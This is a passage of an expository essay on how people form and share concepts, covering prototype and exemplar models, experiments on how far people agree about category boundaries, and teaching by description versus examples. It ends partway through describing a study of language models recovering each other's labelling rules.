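The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, ignoring its sign, and the weights work as before. The function exp(−z) is 1 when z is 0 and falls towards 0 as z grows, so an identical case has a similarity of 1 and a distant one has a similarity close to 0. The agent's sensitivity, c, sets how fast similarity falls with distance. At a distance of 0.5, similarity is 0.37 if c is 2 and 0.007 if c is 10.

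The agent then adds up the new thing's similarities to all the remembered members of each category. With two categories, A and B, the probability of answering A is

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

where S_A is the summed similarity to the remembered members of A, and S_B is the same for B.

Adding distances inside the exponential has the same effect as multiplying the similarities on separate dimensions, which is how Medin and Schaffer wrote their model. Their example is a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways but isn't alive. If similarity on that dimension is close to 0, the whole product is close to 0, however good the other matches are. If the similarities were added instead, the other matches would still raise the total considerably.

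Multiplication also gives close matches an advantage. Suppose each mismatched dimension multiplies similarity by s = 0.3. A thing that differs from one remembered case on one dimension and from another on three has a total similarity of s + s³ = 0.327. A thing that differs from both on two dimensions has a total of only 2s² = 0.18, although the average number of mismatches is the same. Classifying by exemplars may therefore admit an odd-looking thing to a category because it closely resembles one odd-looking member.

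### The same training cases, different verdicts

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, used categories that show this difference. Students learned to sort 14 nonsense words into two groups of seven. In one set, the prototypes were *gafuzi* for category A and *wysero* for category B, which have different letters in every position. Five more words in each category differed from their own prototype by one letter, such as *wafuzi* in A. The seventh was an exception that differed by one letter from the other category's prototype. For example, *wysezo* belonged to A, although it shares five letters with *wysero* and only one with *gafuzi*.

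The table shows how often an agent would answer A under each rule if it weighted all six letters equally and never guessed. In Smith and Minda's version of the prototype rule, the probability of answering A is the share of letters that match *gafuzi*. An agent using the exemplar rule remembers all 14 words. A sensitivity of 13.5 is the average Smith and Minda estimated for students at the end of one experiment, and 3 is a low value for comparison.

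| Word | Letters shared with *gafuzi* | Prototype rule | Exemplar rule, c = 3 | Exemplar rule, c = 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *gafuzi*, prototype of A | 6 | 100% | 79% | 94% |
| *wafuzi*, ordinary member of A | 5 | 83% | 76% | 99% |
| *wysezo*, exception in A | 1 | 17% | 39% | 86% |
| *wysuzi*, a new word | 3 | 50% | 57% | 66% |

A prototype user and a sensitive exemplar user would therefore usually disagree about *wysezo*, even though both have studied it with the correct label. They can also disagree about words neither has seen. *Wysuzi* has three letters from each prototype, so the prototype rule doesn't favour either category. The exemplar rule favours A, because four of the six remembered words that differ from it by two letters belong to A.

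Smith and Minda found that the same people could behave in both ways. In their second experiment, 16 students sorted the set of words that included exceptions for 560 trials, and a buzzer sounded after each mistake. For more than 200 trials, they got better at sorting the prototypes but not the exceptions. Each exception had come up 16 times by then, but the students still put the exceptions in the wrong category about as reliably as they put ordinary words in the right one. They learned the exceptions later in the experiment.

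Smith and Minda fitted each model to each student's answers and added up the squared errors over the 14 words. In the first 168 trials, the average error was 0.47 for the prototype model and 0.56 for the exemplar model. In the last 168, it was 0.65 for the prototype model and 0.30 for the exemplar model. In the early trials, exemplar model settings that matched the students' poor results on the exceptions predicted accuracy on the prototypes that was 19 percentage points too low, and settings that matched their results on the prototypes predicted accuracy on the exceptions that was 44 points too high. Simple rules based on one or two letters did far worse than either model in the first experiment.

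The shift depends on what people have to learn. With four-letter words and only four words in each category, the prototype model had no advantage at any stage. Smith and Minda suggest that small, poorly separated categories encourage people to memorise the items from the start. They leave open whether people late in learning compare each word with all the others they remember or have just memorised the awkward ones.

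Two people who have studied the same labelled cases may disagree because one has had more practice. Two programs given the same cases can also disagree. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the label of the most similar item it has stored. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, point out that, technically, prototype and exemplar models differ only in how many stored points stand for a category. They describe two ways to reduce the number. Editing deletes any training case that its nearest neighbours would misclassify, while condensing keeps a subset that still classifies every training case correctly. Editing Smith and Minda's 14 words, using three neighbours, would delete exactly the two exceptions, and the program would then put *wysezo* in B. If the words were condensed instead, it would put *wysezo* in A.

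MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, offer a single mechanism for the whole shift. Their program, a version of an older system called Cobweb, sorts cases into a tree. The ends of the branches are single cases, and the groups above them record how common each feature is among their members. As each case arrives, the program can add it to a group, start a new group, merge two groups or split one. It chooses whichever makes the groups most informative about features, as measured by their mutual information:

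I(X; G) = Σ p(x, g) log [p(x, g) / (p(x) p(g))]

Here p(x, g) is the probability that a thing has the features x and belongs to group g, p(x) and p(g) are the probabilities of each on its own, and Σ sums over every combination of x and g. The result is 0 if knowing a thing's group doesn't help predict its features. To classify a new case, the program combines predictions from the parts of the tree that match it best. The program behaves like a prototype model when those parts are large groups and like an exemplar model when they are single cases.

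In 16 simulated runs of Smith and Minda's experiment, the program misclassified the exceptions at first, did not improve on them for a while, and then learned them. The timing depends on a smoothing parameter, α, which adds imaginary observations of every possible feature value to the program's counts. When α is high, a group needs many members before its real observations outweigh the imaginary ones, so the program relies on large groups until an exception has appeared often enough to get its own group.

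MacLellan and colleagues set α to 2 because that value produced the shift. When α was below 0.6, the program classified everything correctly from the first set of 56 trials. Yet they used 0.1 to simulate Medin and Schaffer's experiments, because it fitted those results better than 0.01 or 1 did. At that setting, the program would have skipped the prototype stage in Smith and Minda's task. The account therefore shows that one mechanism can produce the shift, but it does not yet predict when people will make it. Two copies of the program with different values of α could also study the same words in the same order and still disagree about *wysezo* for much of their training.

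It is still unclear which format people use for concepts such as cups or fruit. Exemplar models have generally done better than prototype models on artificial categories with complicated boundaries. But Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, report that this advantage did not hold in a study by Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, which used 10,000 natural images and more than 500,000 human decisions.

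### Similar in what respects?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until someone specifies the respects in which they are similar. Any two things have endless properties in common. A cup and a cathedral, for instance, both weigh less than the Moon. How similar two qualities are also depends on what has them. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, describe a finding that people consider grey hair more like white hair than black hair, but a grey cloud more like a black cloud than a white one.

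In a similarity model, the dimensions and attention weights specify the respects in which items are compared. Once these are fixed, similarity has a definite value, and predictions based on it can turn out to be wrong. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky placed 16 items in a similarity space based on how often people mistook one for another. He then used those positions to predict how people would sort the same items in four different tasks. The predictions were accurate, but they depended on the assumption that people distribute their attention differently from one task to the next.

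That gives similarity a definite meaning, but it doesn't explain where the weights come from. Hampton lists this among the standing criticisms of prototype theory, which doesn't explain why people attend to some features and not others. Goodman's objection is therefore serious for anyone who hopes to share a concept by sharing its prototype. Ana and Ben had the same typical cup and the same typical bowl, but neither prototype specified how much shape should count.

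People may compare cases along different dimensions. Goldstone and colleagues describe experiments in which people often call an animal a skunk if it has a skunk's internal organs, skunk parents and skunk offspring, even though it looks exactly like a raccoon. Someone who had learned the two words from photographs, and compared animals only by their looks, would call it a raccoon. More photographs of typical skunks would not help, because they don't show ancestry.

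### Odd numbers and pet fish

Another objection is that typicality may have nothing to do with membership. In 1983 the psychologists Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman reported that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they accept that a whole number is either odd or not. People gave graded ratings despite a precise definition, as they did when they thought some triangles less "real" than others. So the ratings that Rosch and Mervis collected can't by themselves show that people decide whether something is a fruit by comparing it with a typical fruit.

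The objection is right about odd numbers. Two people could have different ideas of a typical odd number and still agree that 447 is odd, because both can check whether it is divisible by 2. The same goes for some everyday words. *Compositionality and Concepts* (Hampton, 2017) cites a study in which children and adults choosing pictures of grandmothers responded to both the criterion, a woman with a grandchild, and the stereotypical age and appearance. Whales have many of the features people associate with fish, as Goldstone and colleagues note, but people still class them as mammals.

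The link between typicality and membership is stronger for words without an accepted test. In *Concepts as Prototypes*, Hampton reports that for most borderline items, how typical people judge an item to be predicts how likely they are to include it. This follows from the threshold model but not from a strict definition. People probably use an accepted criterion where they have one and judge by resemblance where they don't. Two people can then disagree because only one of them knows, or accepts, the criterion.

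The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that concepts can't be prototypes, because concepts must combine. People can understand phrases they have never heard before, apparently because a phrase's meaning depends on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. Prototypes don't seem to combine in this way. A typical pet is a cat or a dog, and a typical fish is a cod or a trout, but a typical pet fish is something like a goldfish, which isn't a typical pet or a typical fish.

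Hampton replies that people's judgments don't follow the logic of combination either, as with the lift and the mushroom. In another study, he asked 36 people which of 43 activities were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, the same people judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". In these combined categories, they included 54% of the activities they had called sports but not games, and 25% of those they had called games but not sports. They left out activities they had put in both categories only 11% of the time, so the errors weren't just random changes of mind.

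His explanation is again that people pool the features of the two concepts. Suppose that sports have three typical features, games have three others, and an activity needs two of a category's three features to belong to it. The combined prototype has six features, and four should be enough to belong. An activity with all three features of sports and only one feature of games passes the combined test, although it fails the test for games.

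Pooling explains the mistakes well but doesn't fully answer Fodor and Lepore. Hampton also found that combined concepts lose some features and gain others. When people described pets that are birds, they left out "cuddly", which they associate with pets, and "flies south in winter", which they associate with birds. They added "lives in a cage" and "talks", which they had not listed for either pets or birds. Similarly, Goldstone and colleagues report that people think of wooden spoons as fairly large, though they don't think this of spoons or wooden things in general.

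People presumably get these extra features from experience with parrots and kitchens, so two people with identical prototypes for "pet" and "bird" could still form different prototypes for "pet bird". Definitions have an advantage here. If a pet fish is anything that is both a pet and a fish, two people who agree on those conditions will agree about goldfish, even if a goldfish is not a typical pet or a typical fish.

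## How far people agree on definitions and on cases

This advantage of definitions depends on people accepting the same conditions. Psychologists have measured how much people agree on those conditions and on which cases a concept covers. The better studies ask everyone the same questions twice, some time apart, because a difference between two people means little if each would have answered differently on another day.

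### Which cases people disagree about

For *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and asked again four weeks later. The students disagreed with each other about moderately typical items, such as bookends as furniture, and often changed their own answers. They agreed much more, and changed their answers much less, on highly typical items and on unrelated ones, such as a cucumber as furniture.

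Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed students' answers about whether 482 items belonged to particular categories. For 324 of the items, or 67%, between 5% and 95% of the answers were yes. The lists included many doubtful cases, so this figure doesn't show how often people disagree in daily life. More typical items usually received more yes answers, but fish were an exception. Items that other students had rated between 5 and 6 out of 10 as examples of fish received between 20% and 90% yes answers. Whales, porpoises and seals received fewer than their typicality would predict, presumably because many students knew that they are mammals.

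Berlin and Kay's finding about colours fits this pattern, and so does an experiment by the linguist William Labov. In 1973 he varied the height and width of vessels and asked people whether each was a cup or a bowl. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019) reports that people largely agreed about vessels of extreme height or width, and agreed less as the proportions became more moderate.

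A group could split evenly over whether bookends are furniture in two ways. Half of its members might always say yes and the other half always no. Two different people would then agree half the time, while each person would always agree with their own earlier answer. Alternatively, everyone might be undecided and answer at random, in which case people would match both each other and their own earlier answers only half the time. Comparing people's answers could reveal a lasting difference between them only in the first case.

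The Princeton students were somewhere between the two. Individuals wavered on the same items that divided the group, but Hampton and Passanisi note that the students were considerably more consistent with themselves than with each other.

Koriat and Sorka (2017) propose that people waver because they construct a verdict on the spot from a small sample of considerations, rather than looking up a stored one. In their account, the sample comes from a pool that people of the same background largely share. Suppose 60% of the considerations about bookends favour calling them furniture, and each person draws five at random and goes with the majority. Each person then has about a 68% chance of saying yes, and two people with the same pool will agree only 57% of the time. If 90% of the considerations pointed the same way, as they might for chairs, the two would agree 98% of the time. As the theory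 predicts, people who gave the more common answer were faster and more confident than people who gave the less common one.

A shared pool can't be the whole explanation, though. If everyone drew from the same pool, people would agree with each other as often as they agree with themselves.

*Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, 2006) found that telling people what a classification was for did not generally make them agree more with each other or with their own earlier answers. An unstated purpose could cause disagreement, since a television might count as furniture to someone designing the look of a living room but not to someone planning its electrical outlets. In the study, three groups of 20 students in Chicago judged 24 items in each of eight categories, then repeated the task three to four weeks later. One group was given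 no context, another read that its answers would serve a technical purpose, such as tax regulation, and the third read that they would serve a practical one, such as a mail-order catalogue.

The same paper describes unpublished experiments by Braisby and Franks, in which context did change people's verdicts. Taking a sculptor's perspective instead of a biologist's, for example, made people give more weight to appearance when deciding whether an object was an egg. The difference may be that people can work out from a sculptor's perspective which features to attend to, but can't work out from "this is for tax purposes" whether a tax office would count a television.

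### Agreement with oneself and with other people

Typicality ratings are finer than yes-or-no answers, and researchers usually compare them by correlation. A correlation of 1 between two people means that their ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) summarises two sets of studies from the 1980s. Lawrence Barsalou had students judge how typical items were of their categories, then judge them again later. The correlation between a student's two sets of judgments fell during the first 24 hours and then levelled off at about 0.8. The average correlation between different students was only 0.3 to 0.6.

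Francis Bellezza asked people to list examples of categories or write definitions of them on two occasions, a week apart. Hampton and Passanisi later asked people to rate how typical 12 examples were of a category, and how important 12 features were for deciding whether something belongs to it. In all of these studies, a person's answers on different occasions were more alike than the answers of different people.

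| Task | Same person, two occasions | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Judging typicality (Barsalou) | about 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Producing examples (Bellezza) | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Producing definitions (Bellezza) | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Rating typicality (Hampton and Passanisi, first study) | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Rating importance of features (same study) | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Averages hide most of this variation. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of n people should correlate at about

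nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.4 and n = 20, that is 8 / 8.6, or 0.93. This is how Barsalou could find that average ratings were more than 0.90 reliable while individuals agreed only moderately. For the same reason, the results of Rosch and Mervis, which used averages, don't show that any two of their students had the same prototype.

Bellezza found that two people overlapped twice as much in the examples they produced as in their definitions, but people were also less consistent with themselves over a week when they wrote definitions. If we treat changes over the week as noise and divide each between-person figure by the matching within-person figure, agreement is still higher for examples (0.64) than for definitions (0.46), but the gap is smaller.

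Asking people for definitions also tests which features come to mind rather than which they would accept. One person may define a bird by its feathers and another by its beak, yet each may readily accept the other's definition. When Hampton and Passanisi gave people a list of features instead of asking them to produce their own, agreement about features (0.32) was almost as high as agreement about examples (0.37). The comparison is rough, because these figures depend on which items are on the list, and easy items raise correlations just as they raise kappa. In a later study, agreement on typicality rose to 0.52, which Hampton and Passanisi attributed to including a clear member and a clear non-member in each list.

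More importantly, Bellezza didn't have people apply each other's definitions or generalise from each other's examples. His results show that the examples people volunteer are more alike than their definitions, but not which of the two would lead people to draw the same boundary. The examples that come to mind first are probably typical ones, which give little information about where the boundary is.

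### Similar judgments about examples, different judgments about features

The more two people agree about which sports are typical, the more one would expect them to agree about which features are important to sport. Hampton and Passanisi mention that some people count darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking only 40% of the time, while others do the reverse. The first group ought to think skill more important to sport, and the second physical effort.

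To test this, Hampton and Passanisi had students at a Sicilian university rate examples and features of insects, sports, fish, tools, science and vegetables. Two weeks later the students did it again. The analysis of the 20 students who remained after screening went as follows, separately for each category:

1. For each of the 190 possible pairs of students, correlate their typicality ratings. This gives the pair's similarity in judging examples.
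2. Do the same with their importance ratings, which gives the pair's similarity in judging features.
3. Check that these similarities last, by correlating the 190 values from the first session with the 190 from the second.
4. Correlate the pairs' similarity in judging examples with their similarity in judging features.

The third step gave average correlations of 0.28 for examples and 0.33 for features. These are modest but clearly above zero, so the students differed in stable ways. The fourth step gave a correlation of 0.07.

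Even a correlation of 0.07 may overstate the link. A student who answers carelessly will be unlike everyone else on both tasks, which creates a correlation that has nothing to do with concepts. Hampton and Passanisi therefore also compared different categories, testing, for example, whether students who agreed about which fish are typical also agreed about which features of sports are important. These correlations averaged 0.09, slightly higher than when both tasks concerned the same category.

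Besides noise, copying and the choice of features were possible problems. Some students seemed to have copied from each other, which would also make pairs look alike on everything. Hampton and Passanisi left out five of them, but putting them back raised the matched and unmatched correlations about equally, to 0.15 and 0.17. The features were probably suitable, since an item's average typicality across a wider set of examples correlated at 0.80 with the number of them it had, compared with 0.82 for a full list of 29 to 39 features.

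Four more samples gave similar results. In two, students did the tasks two weeks apart so that one could not interfere with the other, and the matched correlations were 0.05 and −0.07. Participants in the third ranked the items instead of rating them. Their matched correlation was 0.15 against a background of 0.05, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the last, from about 1985, 25 London students judged ten categories in English, and the matched correlation was −0.01. Hampton and Passanisi calculate that the first four samples together had a 90% chance of detecting a matched correlation just 0.07 above the background.

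### When a link does appear

This result is surprising, because people must use features of some sort to decide what is a sport. Djalal, Hampton and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization*, repeated the test with different tasks and then tried a more direct one. They asked 16 Dutch-speaking adults to list the properties of eight categories as if explaining the words to someone who didn't know them. The same people then picked out the members of each category from 15 pictures. Across pairs of people, similarity in the properties listed was again almost uncorrelated with agreement about the pictures (0.03 and −0.07 for two measures of similarity).

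In the direct test, other people judged which properties each pictured item had. Djalal and colleagues then scored every picture by how many of a given person's own properties applied to it, and measured how well that score predicted the person's choices. They repeated this with 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, which matched each person's properties with somebody else's choices. The score carried more weight in predicting choices in the real data than in 98.7% of the shuffled versions.

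Properties that a person hadn't listed, but others had, predicted the choices even more strongly. So people apparently use many features that they don't mention when asked to explain a word. In a second study, with 75 students in the analysis, people said yes or no to properties from a ready-made list. This time the properties they endorsed predicted their verdicts, and the ones they rejected made no significant difference. Offering someone a list of features may therefore reveal more about how they draw a boundary than asking them for a definition.

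Djalal and colleagues suggest several reasons why comparing pairs of people could miss the link between features and verdicts. One is that two people can consider the same features important but disagree about which things have them, just as jurors can accept the same definition but dispute whether its conditions are met. Agreement on features would then predict agreement on verdicts less well, even if each person's verdicts followed from the features they considered important.

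Another reason is that unreliable measurements pull correlations towards zero. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Djalal and colleagues report that correcting for unreliability gives an average correlation of 0.35, which would be a weak but real link. That is probably too high, because the reliabilities they cite, 0.18 to 0.51, are for single sessions, whereas Hampton and Passanisi averaged each person's ratings over two sessions before comparing the tasks. Hampton and Passanisi put the reliability of the averaged data at 0.43 for typicality and 0.49 for importance in the first study, and at 0.61 and 0.49 in the study that used rankings. These figures give corrected correlations of about 0.15 in the first study and 0.27 in the ranking study. The same correction raises the background correlations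 to about 0.20 and 0.09, so a link remains only in the ranking study.

Hampton also describes a study in which he and Passanisi tried to reveal the link by placing the two tasks together. They had 188 students judge the examples and the features of one category, sports or fish, before moving on to the other. With ordinary instructions, the matched correlations were 0.25 for sports and 0.29 for fish, compared with a background of 0.16. When the instructions explicitly told students to base the second task on the first, the correlation was 0.24 for fish but only 0.03 for sports. The correlations would vary by about 0.09 through chance alone, so this is weak evidence that doing the tasks together helps, and there is no sign that telling people to be consistent does.

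Hampton tentatively suggests that the two tasks draw on different kinds of knowledge. People may judge whether snooker is a typical sport by how close it seems to their prototype, but judge whether exercise is important to sport by recalling what they have heard about the value of sport. Expertise doesn't seem to reliably prevent inconsistency, since the behavioural biologists' general statements about behaviour contradicted their verdicts on particular phenomena. Those contradictions are compatible with Djalal and colleagues' results, because the features a person states can predict most of their verdicts and still conflict with some.

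### How many versions of a concept there are

If people differ in stable ways, they might fall into groups that each have their own version of a concept. Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), tried to count these versions. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one an animal or an American politician as a target. Someone whose target was a finch answered 36 questions, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each question appeared twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time.

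Marti and colleagues report average agreement between people of 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across the targets, and conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. This can't be right if the figure is the share of matching answers. When a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. An average of 50% would therefore require people to split evenly on every question, including whether a robin or a whale is more like a finch, and 33% would be impossible. The figure may be corrected for chance. If the correction works like kappa, with chance agreement at 50%, the reported average corresponds to about 75% matching answers, still well below 88%.

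The count of versions, which doesn't depend on that figure, comes from a statistical model that sorted people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The model added a group only when the better fit outweighed the extra complexity. This gave 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group for an animal, and 13% to 33% for a politician.

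To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many species turn up only once in a sample, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. The basic version adds about f₁² / 2f₂ to the number observed, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. For example, a sample of ten groups, including four with one member and two with two, would suggest about four more. Using a refined version, they concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning.

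That number is less certain than the finding that there is more than one. The model treats everyone as equally reliable, so it may count an unusually careless person as a group of one, and groups of one drive the estimate upwards.

The groups also may not differ in what they mean by "finch". Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a seal or a salmon and still pick out the same birds as finches. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on the respects in which people compare things, but reply that different answers must still reflect some underlying difference. That is true, but the difference could be in how much attention people give each respect, or in their beliefs about seals. On Rey's view, either would be a difference in people's conceptions of finches, not in the concept.

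A second experiment asked 1,000 people whether features such as "smart" applied to the same animals and politicians, instead of asking for similarity ratings. It found 6 to 11 groups per animal and 6 to 16 per politician, so the result doesn't depend on one way of asking. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. That disagreement may come from different ideas of grace, or just from different opinions of seals.

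The 2019 study by Martí and colleagues is smaller but bears more directly on boundaries, because participants had to classify cases. In it, 104 people (93 after exclusions) chose between opposites for difficult cases, such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child and whether dusk is day or night. When a question was repeated in slightly different words, people gave the same answer 86% of the time. Using the same kind of model, the researchers found about five versions of each word's meaning, for both everyday and political words. They chose cases they expected to divide people, so the disagreement they found is closer to the maximum than to the usual amount.

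### Expecting others to agree

Both studies also asked people how many others out of 100 would give the same answer. In the 2023 study, people guessed about two thirds almost regardless of the true figure. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared thought most others would agree with them. Guesses rose reliably only for answers that more than about 80% of people shared.

A guess of two thirds is reasonable. On a question that splits people 80 to 20, the average person shares an answer with 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the others. Someone who always guessed two thirds would be about right on average over many such questions, but badly wrong whenever they were in the minority. So the 2023 results mainly show that people can't tell which of their judgments are unusual. The 2019 results are better evidence that people overestimate agreement, because the guesses for those borderline cases were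 too high for most answers and rarely too low.

People who don't expect to disagree have little reason to compare verdicts on difficult cases, so differences in where they draw a concept's boundary can last a long time. Hesitation may be a better sign of disagreement than their own estimates of it. Koriat and Sorka found that people who give the less common answer tend to be slower and less confident, so a case that makes someone hesitate is a good one to check with somebody else.

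## Passing a concept on by description or by examples

Someone who has settled where a concept's boundary lies can pass it on by describing it or by showing labelled cases. People can read the words of a description differently. Cases avoid that problem, but any set of them fits many rules, and the learner has to pick one.

Wittgenstein noticed that pointing at an example can leave open what a word means. In *Philosophical Investigations* he imagines someone who defines the number two by pointing at two nuts and saying that this is called "two". The listener may take "two" to be the name of that group of nuts. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known example in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at more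 rabbits won't settle it, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages.

People still learn words from a handful of examples, so they must be ignoring most of the rules that fit those examples. If teacher and learner ignore the same ones, the ambiguity can disappear. For example, if both assume that a new word names a kind of animal, they never consider parts or stages of a rabbit, and labelling a hare and a squirrel "not gavagai" rules out many of the remaining meanings.

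### How many examples single out a rule

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, the computer scientists Goldman and Kearns measure how many examples are still needed to identify a rule once the set of candidate rules is known. For a single rule, this is the size of the smallest set of labelled cases that fits that rule and no other candidate. The teaching dimension of the whole set of candidates is the number for the rule that needs the most cases.

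Suppose objects have ten features, each present or absent, and the concept is "features 1 and 2 are both present". The learner knows only that the rule requires certain features to be present and ignores the others. Each feature is either required or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, including the one that requires nothing and admits every object. Stating the rule therefore takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no answers.

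A teacher who uses examples needs three.

| Features the object has | Verdict | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and 2 | yes | 4 |
| All except 1 | no | 2 |
| All except 2 | no | 1 |

The first object belongs without having features 3 to 10, so the rule can't require any of those. It could still require feature 1, feature 2, both or neither, but the other two objects show that it requires both. Rules that require nine or ten features take ten examples each, so the teaching dimension of this set is 10.

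Random examples are much less efficient. A rule that is wrong about more than 5% of objects fits a random example with a probability below 0.95, so it fits m of them in a row with a probability below 0.95ᵐ, which is less than e^(−0.05m). To be 95% confident that none of the 1,024 candidates survives by luck, the learner needs

1,024 × e^(−0.05m) ≤ 0.05

which gives m ≥ 198.5, or 199 examples. That is a guarantee for the worst case, and most learners would need fewer.

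All of these numbers depend on which rules the learner considers. If the learner considered every possible way of sorting the 1,024 objects, the three examples would leave 2¹⁰²¹ possible rules, and the teacher would have to label every object. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) mentions an infinite set of rules in which no finite number of examples singles out any rule. The same is true of minimum heights. Someone who counts men as tall from 1.835 metres upwards can state the rule with one number, but examples of tall and short men only narrow the range in which the threshold must lie.

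The numbers also depend on the learner looking for a rule. Suppose another learner gives each new object the label of the most similar case in the table. An object with all ten features differs from the first case in eight features and from each of the other two in only one, so this learner rejects it, although it has features 1 and 2. The two learners agree on the three cases they have both seen, but they disagree about 372 of the 1,024 possible objects, or 36%, and their kappa is 0.22.

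A teacher who knew how this learner works could prevent the problem without adding examples, by choosing as negative cases an object with only feature 1 and an object with only feature 2. These single out the rule for the first learner just as well, and each differs from the positive case only in a feature that matters. The learner who copies the nearest case now gets all 1,024 objects right. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), Salzberg and colleagues studied this kind of teaching, in which the teacher knows the learner's method, such as nearest-neighbour. The learner could also have solved the problem by giving all the attention weight to features 1 and 2, but the examples were supposed to teach it which features matter.

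### Telling and showing among people

Human teachers don't know exactly which rules their students are considering. To test how well they teach with words, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (*The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, 2019) paired 224 online participants as teacher and student. In each of five rounds, the teacher clicked through 50 drawings of things such as birds or flowers to find out which belonged to a made-up species. Membership depended on one or more features, joined by "and" or "or". The teacher then explained the species to the student in an unrestricted online chat, and both sorted the same 50 new drawings.

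The students had seen no labelled drawings, but on average they were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. They also spent 57 seconds less on learning, although the teachers' time included compulsory clicks on all 50 drawings.

Students and teachers had similar accuracy but drew the concept's boundary differently. On average, a student and their teacher disagreed on 11.1 of the 50 drawings, or 22%. Students disagreed with other teachers of the same concept on 13.5 drawings, and with teachers picked at random on 19.9. So the students picked up some of their teacher's misunderstandings and added errors of their own.

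About half of the relevant messages were generalisations, such as "they have saber teeth", which don't make clear whether saber teeth are necessary, sufficient or just common. Some of the largest gaps between teachers and students arose when a teacher didn't use the ordinary word for a feature. For example, one teacher described wingless bugs as being like a worm.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared teaching by words with teaching by demonstration in a two-player computer game. The screen contained objects that differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow, and collecting one gained or lost a point. Only the teacher could see which objects gained points. Some teachers sent the learner written messages, while others replayed the level as the learner watched. Neither group of learners was taught with examples that a teacher had chosen. After ten rounds,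 the learners had to say what each of the eight kinds of object was worth.

In the first experiment, with 416 people, learners did about as well with replays as with words when the rule concerned a single feature, such as that blue objects gain points. The advantage of words grew as the rules became more complex. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with words as with replays for the simplest rule, and about 3.6 times as high for the most complex. Learners who watched replays tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, such as that only triangles gain points.

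In the second experiment, with 568 people, some teachers could see where the valuable objects were but not their colours, shapes or fills. Those who wrote messages could only give descriptions such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which are useless on the next screen. Their learners did much worse when the rule was moderately complex, while replays worked about as well as before. Words had the advantage only when teacher and learner could both see the features the words referred to.

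I don't think this is quite a fair test of examples. In three quarters of the replays, the teachers just collected as many points as they could in the eight seconds allowed. They rarely set out to show the near misses that would have distinguished the right rule from a simpler one.

Teachers had more freedom in Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019), *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*. They learned to sort drawings of fish into two types, and the 101 who did well enough and followed the instructions then prepared three lessons each: one in words, one in examples they made themselves, and one that mixed the two. Another 188 people each studied one lesson. On average, the lessons in words used about 35 words and the lessons in examples used about five examples, which gives the title's 7.17 words per picture.

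Most students learned the categories so well, with half scoring at least 93%, that the experiment couldn't show which kind of lesson was best. Moskvichev and colleagues looked instead at how much material the teachers had felt they needed. When the two types of fish looked alike, teachers wrote more but didn't make more examples. When the fish varied in more features, they made more examples but didn't write more. This fits the idea that words work well for conveying which features matter, and examples for showing exactly where along a feature one type ends and the other begins. The evidence is thin, because the effect of similarity on text length was barely significant, and a longer text isn't necessarily less successful.

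The Santa Fe Institute's *Sharing visual categories through language* summarises a larger paper that Moskvichev and others published in 2023. When teachers could produce as much material as they liked, words and examples worked equally well, and the two together worked best. Words were more reliable than examples when teachers could produce only a little.

### Whether one language model can recover another's rule

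All of these experiments used artificial categories with a few visible features. Concepts such as comic timing are much harder to describe, and Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested whether language models can convey them to each other. They used 1,270 criteria for judging texts in eight fields, including humour, fiction, news, peer review and patents. Their basic test has four steps:

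1. One model receives a short written definition, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labels texts as yes or no.
2. A second model sees 30 of those texts with their labels, but not the definition, and writes a rule that would explain them.
3. The first model labels new texts twice, once by the original definition and once by the second model's rule.
4. The researchers calculate the mutual information between the two sets of labels, as a measure of how much the second model recovered.

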